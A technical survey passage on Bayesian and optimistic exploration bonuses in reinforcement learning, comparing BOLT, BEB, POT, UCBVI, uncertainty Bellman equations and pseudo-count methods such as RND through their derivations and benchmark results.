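With the Full prior, raising the coefficient from the smaller value to the larger one reduces BEB's reward by more than half, but BOLT's by only 4 percent. With the Tied prior, which requires no deliberate exploration, the choice of coefficient has little effect.

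The baseline of 230.2 calls for some caution because Poupart and colleagues had reported 307.8 for an agent without a bonus on the same chain, more than BOLT earned at either coefficient. Different prior weights may explain this.

A coefficient of 150 is approximately $H$ in this experiment, so it gives BOLT its theoretical guarantee, while BEB would need $\beta = 45{,}000$. Kawaguchi ran both algorithms at their theoretical values for 3,000 steps, with $H = 148$. BOLT earned 0.240 per step and BEB 0.148, compared with 0.368 for the optimal policy and 0.160 for always returning to the first state. At these values, BOLT missed about a third of the attainable reward and BEB missed more than half.

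Saturation limits how much BOLT can overrate an action, but not for how long. With $\eta = 150$, imagined observations still make up 60 percent of the evidence about a state-action pair after 100 real observations.

The pattern depended on the chain's slip probability. When Araya-López and colleagues made slips very rare, BEB deteriorated faster at large coefficients, while BOLT stayed almost constant. With a slip probability near one half, the two behaved almost identically.

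In Paint/Polish, an agent has to deliver painted and polished objects without scratches. It knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. BEB's reward again fell much more steeply than BOLT's as the coefficient grew, and this time BOLT also did better when each algorithm used its best coefficient. Too much optimism reduced reward more with this structured prior than with a flat one, because the agent needed much less time to learn.

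The third problem was Marble Maze, where the prior encoded the 16 possible clusters of states and left the agent little to explore. The best scores were -0.445 for BOLT, at $\eta = 2$, and -2.127 for BEB, at $\beta = 0.9$. An agent without a bonus scored -0.590. BEB with $\beta = 0$ is the same as planning without a bonus, so a small enough coefficient, smaller than the experimenters tried, would have brought its score close to -0.590. But someone who did not know the maze would have had no reason to choose such a small value.

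Kawaguchi's experiments illustrate that the best coefficient depends on facts about the environment that the agent has yet to learn. His algorithm uses BOLT's rule with observed frequencies instead of a Dirichlet belief, and usually far fewer imagined observations than $H$. On the ordinary chain, the agent earned 0.357 per step with one imagined observation and 0.343 with eight. Kawaguchi then changed the chain so that an attempt to leave the first state succeeds only 5 percent of the time. With one imagined observation, the agent often got stuck there and earned 0.339 on average, compared with 0.715 with eight. BOLT with its theoretical coefficient earned 0.377. BOLT makes an excessive coefficient less harmful, but the designer still has to guess how much optimism the problem requires.

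### POT: a varying number of imagined observations

BOLT adds the same number of imagined observations whether the hoped-for transition is common or very rare. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, replace the constant $\eta$ with

$$\theta(s,a,s') = \beta\left(P(s'|s,a,b) + \sigma_P(s'|s,a,b) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\beta}}\right)$$

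and cap it at $H$. Here $\sigma_P$ is the posterior standard deviation of the transition probability. The formula approximates how often the transition could plausibly occur within the planning horizon. Chebyshev's inequality gives a likely upper limit on the true probability, and Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a limit on the number of occurrences.

Suppose the agent's counts for an action total 100, including 1 for the hoped-for state. With $\eta = 150$, BOLT raises the estimated probability of reaching that state from 0.01 to 0.60. With $\beta = 150$, the new algorithm, POT ("probably optimistic transition"), adds about 12 observations and raises the probability to 0.11.

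POT's guarantee compares it with a Bayesian planner that disregards any future in which a transition happens implausibly often, which is a weaker benchmark than the Bayes-optimal policy. Kawaguchi and Araya-López leave open how close this planner comes to the Bayes-optimal one. Their bound on the number of bad steps has $\theta^2$ where BOLT's has $H^2$, but the theorem requires such a large $\beta$ that this may be little improvement. For the chain, with $\delta = 0.05$, $H = 148$ and ten rounds of planning, $\beta$ must be about 13,200. $\theta$ then reaches its cap for every transition whose estimated probability and standard deviation add up to more than about 0.005, which makes POT practically the same as BOLT.

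In their experiment, the prior gave each possible transition a count of only 0.02. They tuned every method on the chain and averaged 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Method | Best coefficient | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| POT | 3.2 | 347.5 |
| BOLT | 1.4 | 345.7 |
| BEB | 2.5 | 342.3 |
| MBIE-EB | 2.5 | 336.5 |
| Variance bonus | 4.9 | 326.4 |

The standard errors are about 0.1, so chance does not explain the order, but the details of the experiment might. Sorg and colleagues had measured the equivalent of 346.5 for the variance bonus on the same chain. The two results for that method differ by almost as much as the first and last rows of the table.

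POT also earned more than 300 over the widest range of coefficients, followed by BOLT and BEB. Part of this robustness comes from how $\beta$ is scaled. For a rare transition, $\theta$ is close to $\sqrt{\beta/2}$, so multiplying $\beta$ by 100 multiplies the imagined observations by only about 10. Kawaguchi and Araya-López acknowledge that plotting the coefficients on one scale has no theoretical justification, but defend it as a practical comparison for a designer who has to choose a coefficient.

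When they gave more weight to the uniform prior, which is wrong for the chain, the ranking reversed, and the variance bonus did best while POT did worst. POT explores the least, so it gathers less of the evidence that would correct a mistaken prior. They therefore recommend basing an algorithm's greediness on how much one trusts the prior.

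## Uncertainty about values instead of models: the uncertainty Bellman equation

BOLT's equivalent bonus is zero when all possible outcomes of an action are equally valuable, so it depends on the values of the outcomes as well as the agent's uncertainty about their probabilities. Other methods measure uncertainty about value directly. Their bonus is the standard deviation of a policy's value under the agent's current belief.

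### Three quantities called variance

Papers on exploration use "variance" for three different quantities. Suppose an action ends the episode in one of two states. The agent knows what each state is worth, but may not know the probability $p$ of reaching the better one.

The model variance is the posterior variance of $p$ itself. The bonus of Sorg, Singh and Lewis uses it, as does *Bayesian $\kappa$-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026), where the agent's only task is to learn the model. That agent receives a power of the posterior variance as its reward for each state-action pair and plans in the mean MDP.

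The next-state variance is how much the value of the next state would vary if the average estimate of $p$ were correct, and it includes the randomness of the world. The value variance is the posterior variance of the action's expected value, so it measures only what the agent does not know.

| Belief about p | Worth of the two states | Model variance | Next-state variance | Value variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
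| Certain that p = 0.5 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Uniform | 10 and 10 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 and 10 | 0.083 | 25 | 8.33 |

A bonus based on model variance would encourage the agent to investigate the action in the second row, although nothing it could learn there affects its reward. In the third row, the value variance is the next-state variance divided by 3. For any Dirichlet belief, the divisor is $\alpha_0+1$ when the agent knows the values of the next states, and a uniform belief has $\alpha_0 = 2$.

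### Why per-step bonuses add up to too much

The case for value variance rests on how uncertainty accumulates over several steps. Suppose a policy passes through $L$ states, and the agent's errors about their rewards are independent, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. A bonus of $\sigma$ per step adds up to $L\sigma$. But independent errors partly cancel, and only their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is

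$$\sqrt{L\sigma^2} = \sqrt{L}\,\sigma$$

At $L = 100$, the bonuses amount to $100\sigma$ and the actual uncertainty to $10\sigma$.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) makes this argument about optimistic algorithms in general. Being optimistic about every state and every step separately amounts to assuming that all the estimates are too low at once, which is very unlikely. The paper compares UCRL2, which is such an algorithm, with posterior sampling, which draws one complete MDP from the belief before each episode and follows the optimal policy for it. On chains of up to 100 states, UCRL2's learning time grew roughly as the fifth power of the chain's length, and posterior sampling's grew roughly as the third power.

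*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two actions. One leads to a single reward whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the other to a chain of $H$ rewards with variance $\sigma^2/H$ each. After $n$ trials of each action, the agent's uncertainty about either value has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A per-step bonus adds up to $\sqrt H$ times as much for the chain as for the single reward, so the agent must try the chain $H$ times as often before the two bonuses are equal.

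In a simulation of this problem with $H = 10$, where the single reward was the better choice, an agent with per-step bonuses took much longer on average over 500 runs to settle on that choice than an agent that used the correct uncertainty. The second agent also chose its actions by random sampling instead of adding a fixed bonus, so the summation may not account for the whole difference.

The argument assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If the agent stays in one state for ten steps and does not know that state's reward, it makes the same error ten times. The standard deviation of the total is then $10\sigma$, which equals the sum of the per-step bonuses, while the square-root rule would give only $3.2\sigma$. A structured prior that links many states also makes the errors correlated.

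### UCBVI: next-state variance in a per-step bonus

It is possible to reduce the excess without giving up per-step bonuses. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, took MBIE-EB's scheme, applied it to episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and changed the bonus. Their algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), has a simple version with a bonus of $7H\ell/\sqrt n$, where $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor. The factor $H$ is there because the value of the next state could be anything from 0 to $H$. The refined version uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives a tighter limit on the error of an average when the observations vary little. The leading term of its bonus is

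$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\ell\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\tilde V_{h+1}(s')\big]}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $\tilde V_{h+1}$ is the agent's optimistic value at the next step. Dividing the next-state variance by the count gives nearly the value variance of a Dirichlet belief, as in the third row of the table. UCBVI has no prior, but its leading term is close to a multiple of the standard deviation that a Bayesian agent would compute for that one step.

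The gain comes from an identity that *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) gives in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h - V_1^\pi(s_1)\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big[V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big]$$

The next-state variances along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward. Since the total lies between 0 and $H$, this sum is at most $H^2$, compared with $H^3$ if each of the $H$ variances were bounded separately by $H^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then add up to at most $H^{3/2}$, whereas the simple bonus allows for a total of $H^2$. The regret bound improves by the same factor of $\sqrt H$, from order $H\sqrt{|S||A|T}$ to order $\sqrt{H|S||A|T}$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms. For large $T$, this matches the lower bound for any algorithm.

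"Large" means at least $H^3|S|^3|A|$ steps, or 250,000 for five states, two actions and $H = 10$. The bonus also contains a correction, because the agent has to estimate the next-state variance from values that are themselves uncertain. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduced the constants. In a problem of this size with $\delta = 0.05$, the correction would still stay at its upper limit throughout a run of ten million steps, because it falls below that limit only after the agent has visited a next state more than two billion times. Even so, reducing the leading term of the bonus by a factor of $\sqrt2$, along with the smaller terms, lowered the measured regret by a factor of 1.87.

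Osband and Van Roy conjectured that posterior sampling also achieves the rate with $\sqrt H$. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this conjecture with the same tool, bounding the next-state variances of the sampled value, the true optimal value and the difference between them. In *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022) use a high quantile of the agent's posterior distribution over an action's value as the optimistic estimate, without a Bernstein bonus. They prove regret of the optimal order for sufficiently long runs.

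### Deriving the uncertainty Bellman equation

UCBVI still adds up standard deviations at each step, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues propagate variances and take the square root only at the end. Earlier work had also carried uncertainty through a Bellman equation. Matthew Sobel derived such an equation for the variance of the total reward in 1982, though that variance reflects the randomness of the world. In 1999 Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and David Andre obtained a distribution over values by sampling MDPs from the belief and solving each one. Alexander Hans and Steffen Udluft propagated estimation errors through value iteration in 2009, ignoring the correlations between them to save computation.

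For a fixed policy $\pi$, draw rewards $\hat r$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$ from the belief. The resulting action values satisfy

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues want to bound the variance of $\hat Q_h$ using the variance of $\hat Q_{h+1}$. They assume that values are at most $Q_{\max}$ in size and that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode. If the beliefs about different states are also independent, the values of later states are independent of the current transition probabilities. The proof then takes three steps.

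1. The reward is independent of the rest, so its variance $\mathrm{Var}[\hat r]$ separates from the sum.
2. Write $\bar P$ for the mean transition probabilities. The sum is an average of $\hat P\hat Q/\bar P$ with weights $\pi\bar P$. By Jensen's inequality, the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances, so the sum contributes at most $\sum \pi\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat P\hat Q]/\bar P$.
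3. By independence, $\mathrm{Var}[\hat P\hat Q] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat P]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2] + \bar P^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat Q]$, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2]$ is at most $Q_{\max}^2$.

Putting these together gives a bound with a local part and a propagated part. The uncertainty Bellman equation turns the bound into an equality:

$$u_h(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,u_{h+1}(s',a')$$

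$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[\hat r(s,a)] + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat P(s'|s,a)]}{\bar P(s'|s,a)}$$

By induction backwards from the last step, the equation's solution $u$ is never smaller than the true value variance. The theorem is for the undiscounted case. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the propagated term is multiplied by $\gamma^2$, because multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. O'Donoghue and colleagues add this factor in their deep-learning algorithm, and *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives the same rule for a discounted sum of independent shocks and uses it.

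The equation has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation with $\nu$ as the reward, so an agent can solve it or learn its solution with standard methods. When choosing an action, the agent adds a multiple of $\sqrt{u}$ to each action's value as a bonus.

The bound can be very loose. With a Dirichlet belief and known rewards, $\nu$ equals $Q_{\max}^2(|S|-1)/(\alpha_0+1)$. For five states, a horizon of six steps and counts of 100 for every pair, $\nu$ is 1.43 per step and sums to 8.6 over the episode, which bounds the standard deviation of the value at 2.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 6, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 3 anyway. Even after 100 observations of every pair, the bound therefore barely restricts the uncertainty about the value.

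The assumption about revisiting states also matters. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest satisfying it formally by treating a state at different steps as different states. But if those copies share the same unknown probabilities, their errors are correlated, and $u$ may no longer be an upper bound. The state in which the agent spends ten steps is an example.

### From an upper bound to the exact variance

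In 2020 Zhou, Li and Wang tightened the bound by replacing $\nu$ with the variance of the expected next value, computed with the agent's mean value function $\bar V$. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found the local term that makes the equation exact. For a policy $\pi$ and known rewards, the value variance $U$ satisfies

$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,\bar P(s'|s,a)\,U(s')$$

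$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[V_{\hat P}(s')\big]\Big]$$

where both variances also cover the policy's choice of action. The first term is the next-state variance in the mean MDP, which mixes ignorance with the randomness of the world. The second is the average randomness across the MDPs the agent considers possible, and subtracting it leaves the part due to ignorance.

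Luis and colleagues illustrate the correction with an example equivalent to this one. The agent reaches a middle state with probability 0.6 or 0.7 and otherwise gets nothing. From the middle state, it reaches a reward of 100 with probability 0.4 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally likely, so the value of the starting state is 24, 28, 30 or 35, and its variance is 15.7. The value of the middle state is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25.

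| Method | Variance at the start | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equation | 15.7 | 4.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues, with a maximum value of 100 | 175.5 | 13.2 |

The bound of Zhou and colleagues multiplies the middle state's variance of 25 by 0.65, the average probability of reaching that state. The equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues applies the same weight to a looser figure, about 101. Multiplying a value by 0.65 multiplies its variance by only $0.65^2$, or about 0.42, so a weight of 0.65 makes the propagated term too large. The exact equation keeps this weight and corrects for the excess in the local reward for uncertainty, which is therefore negative here, at $460.7 - 461.3$, or about $-0.6$. The exact equation and the bound of Zhou and colleagues agree if the policy and all the possible MDPs are deterministic.

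The result holds only if the agent never revisits a state and its beliefs about different states are independent. Otherwise, the computed variance can become negative, so Luis and colleagues usually replace negative local terms with zero, which makes the practical algorithm an approximation again. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) extends the exact equation to action values and to agents that avoid uncertainty as well as those that seek it.

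### Experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the uncertainty Bellman equation on 57 Atari games with DQN, an early algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate action values from screen images. A second output of the network estimated $u$, and a linear approximation replaced the visit counts. At each step, the agent added random noise with standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt u$ to each action's value and chose the action with the highest total. After 200 million frames, the median score was 79 percent of a human expert's for plain DQN, 77 percent with a per-step bonus, and 95 percent with the equation. A version that accumulated the uncertainty signal over 150 steps reached 126 percent.

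These scores are now of historical interest. The fairest comparison is between 77 and 95 percent, because the agent with per-step bonuses had no 150-step version. That agent also explored partly by choosing random actions, so adding standard deviations is not the only reason for its lower score. Several of the theorem's assumptions did not hold in the games, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call their algorithm a heuristic.

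Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) showed in *Successor Uncertainties* that an agent that explores by random sampling can explore poorly even when its variances are correct. Consider a task in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions $L$ times in a row. If it samples the value of each action independently, from symmetric distributions around the same mean, it chooses each action with probability 1/2, whatever the variances. It then succeeds with probability at most $2^{-L}$ per episode, which is less than one in a thousand for $L = 10$. Sampling a complete MDP avoids this problem because one favourable draw can lead the agent to make all $L$ choices correctly. An agent that adds a fixed multiple of $\sqrt u$ to its value estimates also avoids it, since it does not sample.

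Luis and colleagues used such a fixed multiple. They compared their variance with that of Zhou and colleagues, with posterior sampling, and with the plain variance of values across a set of sampled MDPs. In DeepSea, the agent descends a grid, receives a small penalty for each move right, and finds a reward only if it moves right at every step. Over 1,000 episodes and five random seeds, their method had the lowest regret at every grid size. It also had the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes in a maze of seven rooms, where the agent can revisit states.

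A more accurate variance does not easily explain the maze result. With enough samples, the plain variance across sampled MDPs converges to the true value variance for a given policy, even when states repeat. Yet Luis and colleagues report that this plain variance was larger than the estimates from the two uncertainty equations and led to much higher regret. The equations may have done better because they understated the uncertainty, so the agent explored less. In a pendulum task with continuous states, an agent that averaged over its models and received no bonus also performed well.

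More recent work uses neural networks to estimate value uncertainty. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) chooses the policy whose value is most uncertain, measured by disagreement within a set of networks. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, train networks to cancel fixed random functions on the data the agent has seen, so whatever remains elsewhere indicates novelty. They could propagate these remainders with their signs, so that the remainders partly cancel along a path as independent errors do, or propagate their absolute values, which add up. Absolute values gave a more stable signal and consistently better exploration, even though the uncertainty Bellman equation was meant to replace this kind of summation.

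### Value variance and the Bayes-optimal policy

A larger sum can be useful because the uncertainty Bellman equation describes one fixed policy, while the agent is looking for the best one. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps, and each choice affects only the reward at that step. Its beliefs about the rewards are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The value of any fixed policy then has a standard deviation of $10\sigma$. But the best policy takes the better action at every step, so its expected value is $100\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about $56\sigma$. A bonus of one standard deviation of a fixed policy's value is therefore far too small to be optimistic about the best policy, while per-step bonuses of $\sigma$ add up to $100\sigma$, which is more than enough. Tightening the bonus to fit one policy can thus remove the optimism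 that the guarantees for MBIE-EB and UCBVI depend on.

The Bayes-optimal policy does not need optimism, since it weighs the expected gain from a change of belief. Value variance is closer to this than model variance in one respect, because it ignores uncertainty that has no effect on reward. But it still counts uncertainty that cannot affect a decision. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5, and the agent knows that a risky arm's average payoff lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4. No result could make the risky arm the better choice. Under a uniform belief, the risky arm's average payoff has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.115, so an agent that adds three standard deviations values the arm at 0.55 and pulls it. Dearden, Friedman and Andre used a better measure for this case. They estimated how much the agent would gain on average if it learned an action's true value and could then change its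 choice, which here is zero.

Value variance also does not reflect whether the agent has time to use what it learns. With one pull left in the bandit whose safe arm gives a reward of 0.55, information has no value, but an agent that adds one standard deviation to its estimate of 0.5 for the risky arm still pulls that arm.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that, in a bandit where the agent can give up an arm, the Bayes-optimal exploration bonus never falls when the posterior variance rises. With a wider belief, the next observation can move the estimate further, and the agent can exploit a good result and give up the arm after a bad one. But the size of the bonus also depends on the observation noise and the discount factor. A Beta(50,50) belief about an arm's success probability has a standard deviation of 0.050, but one more pull moves the estimate by only 0.005. In this respect,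 a bonus based on value variance is closer to MBIE-EB's than to BEB's.

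## Pseudo-counts: bonuses where no state is seen twice

Visit counts work when an agent keeps returning to a small set of states, but an agent that learns a video game from its screen almost never sees the same image twice. Even if a designer shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, there are about $10^{1593}$ possible frames, and changing one pixel makes a new state. Nearly every count is zero, so a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ stays at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place over another.

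The agent needs a measure of novelty that carries over from one state to similar ones. A Dirichlet prior without structure does not provide this, because it treats all unseen frames alike. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives such a measure, the pseudo-count, from a model of how probable each state is.

### From a rise in probability to a count

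A density model gives every possible state a probability, based on the states the agent has observed so far. Write $\rho(s)$ for the probability of a state before the agent observes it, and $\rho'(s)$ for the probability that the model would give the same state after training on it once more. Bellemare and colleagues treat both numbers as if they came from a table of frequencies, in which $s$ accounts for $\hat N(s)$ of $\hat n$ observations:

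$$\rho(s) = \frac{\hat N(s)}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'(s) = \frac{\hat N(s)+1}{\hat n+1}$$

Solving these two equations for the two unknowns gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,\big(1-\rho'(s)\big)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

Suppose one observation raises a state's probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then $0.02 \times 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94$, out of a total pseudo-count of 97 across all states. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because an estimate that barely changes must already be based on a lot of evidence. The formula returns the ordinary visit count when the density model is a table of frequencies, and the visit count plus the prior's count for that state when the model is a Dirichlet estimate.

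When the density model generalises, a state the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero. Suppose an agent has made 100 observations. It stood at a door in 10 of them and held a key in 20, but never both at once. A density model that treats the two features as independent gives the combination a probability of $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. One observation of the combination would raise this to $\tfrac{11}{101} \times \tfrac{21}{101}$, or about 0.0226, so the pseudo-count is about 7.4.

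Generalisation of this kind is useful when the agent meets a familiar room with an enemy in a slightly different place, but harmful if the new combination is the one that opens the door. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that the density model determines which states count as similar, and leave open how to choose a good one.

### How pseudo-counts grow

Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their scripted agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side began near zero and grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. The real counts were 1,285 for the far side and about 140,000 for the starting position. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these, and the ratio between them also differed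 from the ratio between the real counts.

A theorem in the same paper explains the discrepancy. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of observations that a state accounts for in the long run. Let $r(s)$ be the limit of the model's probability divided by the observed frequency, and $\dot r(s)$ the limit of the ratio between the amounts by which one more observation raises each of them. If these limits exist and $\dot r(s)$ is positive, then

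$$\frac{\hat N(s)}{N(s)} \;\to\; \frac{r(s)}{\dot r(s)} \cdot \frac{1-\mu(s)\,r(s)}{1-\mu(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the real count. Correct probabilities do not guarantee correct counts. If the door and the key really are independent, the model's probability for the combination is exact, and $r(s)=1$. Its pseudo-count still grows about 3.8 times as fast as the real count, because every observation of the door or the key alone also adds evidence.

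Pseudo-counts also depend on the density model's learning rate. If the model moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation, the pseudo-count is $\rho(s)(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.001, a state that makes up 1 percent of all observations never gets a pseudo-count much above 10, so a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ never falls much below 0.32. With $\alpha = n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations, the same state's pseudo-count after a million observations is about 100, compared with a real count of 10,000. Only a rate of order $1/n$ makes pseudo-counts grow in proportion to real counts.

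### Information gain and the choice between 1/n and 1/√n

Psychologists and roboticists had long studied a different kind of bonus, which rewards an agent for learning something. One measure of learning is information gain. Suppose the density model is a Bayesian mixture: it holds a belief $w$ over a class of simpler models and averages their predictions. Let $w'$ be the belief after one observation of $s$. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(w'\,\|\,w)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is often too hard to compute, but the prediction gain is easy:

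$$\mathrm{PG}(s) = \log\rho'(s) - \log\rho(s)$$

Bellemare and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{IG}(s) \le \mathrm{PG}(s) \le \frac{1}{\hat N(s)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{PG}(s) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(s)}}$$

The inequalities hold if the pseudo-count comes from the mixture itself and every model in the mixture is learning-positive, meaning that its probability for a state never falls after it observes that state.

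For the first inequality, let $w''$ be the belief after a second observation of $s$. The prediction gain equals the information gain plus $\mathrm{KL}(w'\,\|\,w'')$ plus the average prediction gain of the models in the mixture, and neither addition can be negative. For the others, the definition of the pseudo-count gives

$$\frac{1}{\hat N(s)} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{PG}(s)}-1}{1-\rho'(s)} \ge e^{\mathrm{PG}(s)}-1$$

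and $e^x-1$ is at least $x$ and at least $x^2$ for every $x \ge 0$.

The following figures are for a state that makes up a tenth of all counts, with a Beta belief about its probability:

| Count for the state | Information gain | Prediction gain | 1/N̂ | 1/√N̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.374 | 0.598 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0090 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

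Information gain and prediction gain both shrink as $1/n$, which Kolter and Ng proved too fast for PAC-MDP. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that an agent rewarded for immediate information gain explores too little, so they use a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. Their conclusion depends on using PAC-MDP as the benchmark, since BEB satisfies PAC-BAMDP with a bonus that also shrinks as $1/n$.

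They also compared the bonuses on 60 Atari games, tuning each one's coefficient. After 200 million frames, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ did better than prediction gain, which did better than no bonus. The $1/\hat N$ bonus performed poorly, perhaps because it falls too abruptly, though they call for more experiments. Kolter and Ng had found the opposite on the five-state chain, where the inverse-count bonus did better than the inverse-square-root one.

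The belief in this theorem is about how often states turn up, not about the MDP, although Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite the theorem to support the view that a pseudo-count bonus measures what the agent does not know about its environment. For example, an agent with an exact map of a maze has nothing to learn about the MDP, so the variance bonus for a room it has never entered is zero, while a pseudo-count bonus for that room can be at its maximum.

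### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of pseudo-counts is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, a player has to climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. Most agents at the time explored with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action that looked best. They rarely found any reward in this game, so their average scores were close to zero.

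Bellemare and colleagues gave a DQN agent the bonus

$$B(s) = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(s)+0.01}}$$

which is at most 0.5. The density model, CTS, predicted each pixel from a few of its neighbours. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus scored 2,461 on average at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

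Besides adding the bonus, the experimenters trained the network partly on the total reward that followed each action, instead of only on its own estimate of the next state's value. Without the change in training, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without the bonus, but its value estimates soon deteriorated. In a second experiment with a different learning algorithm, A3C, the agent with the bonus scored 143 when losing a life ended the episode and 1,127 when it did not.

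With the bonus, A3C failed to do clearly better than random play in 10 of 60 games, down from 15 without it. The bonus had a mixed effect on scores, however. When the games included some randomness, A3C scored higher with the bonus in 30 of the 58 games listed and lower in 27.

### Other ways to estimate novelty

The theory requires a density model that trains on each state exactly once, is learning-positive, and learns at a rate of order $1/n$. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images better but does not meet the last two requirements. It trained best with a constant learning rate, so they imposed a decay from outside and set negative prediction gains to zero:

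$$\hat N(s) = \Big(\exp\!\big(0.1\,n^{-1/2}\max(\mathrm{PG}(s),0)\big)-1\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $n$ counts all the model's training steps, not visits to $s$. A prediction gain of 10 gives a pseudo-count of about 10 after 100 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so a room discovered late earns a smaller bonus than an equally surprising room at the start. The agent nevertheless reached a higher top score than its CTS counterpart in 52 of 57 games. CTS builds on a Bayesian method for predicting sequences, but PixelCNN keeps a single set of weights, so it has no posterior and the theorem about information gain cannot apply.

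*#Exploration* (2016), published a few months after the first pseudo-count paper, avoids density models. It projects each state onto a set of random directions, keeps only the signs, and counts how often each resulting code occurs. The counts are exact, but each is for a group of states that share a code, and longer codes make the groups smaller. Two states whose feature vectors are 10 degrees apart share a 16-bit code about 40 percent of the time and a 64-bit code about 3 percent of the time. A designer could combine these counts with a Dirichlet prior over the groups, but the method itself includes no prior or posterior over transitions or rewards.

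Random network distillation (RND) replaces counts with a prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which tends to be large for states unlike those it has trained on. Earlier bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next state, so an agent could earn them indefinitely by watching a television that shows random noise. RND avoids this problem because the state fully determines the fixed network's output.

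In runs of about two billion frames, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that received the bonus but no task reward consistently found more than half of the rooms.

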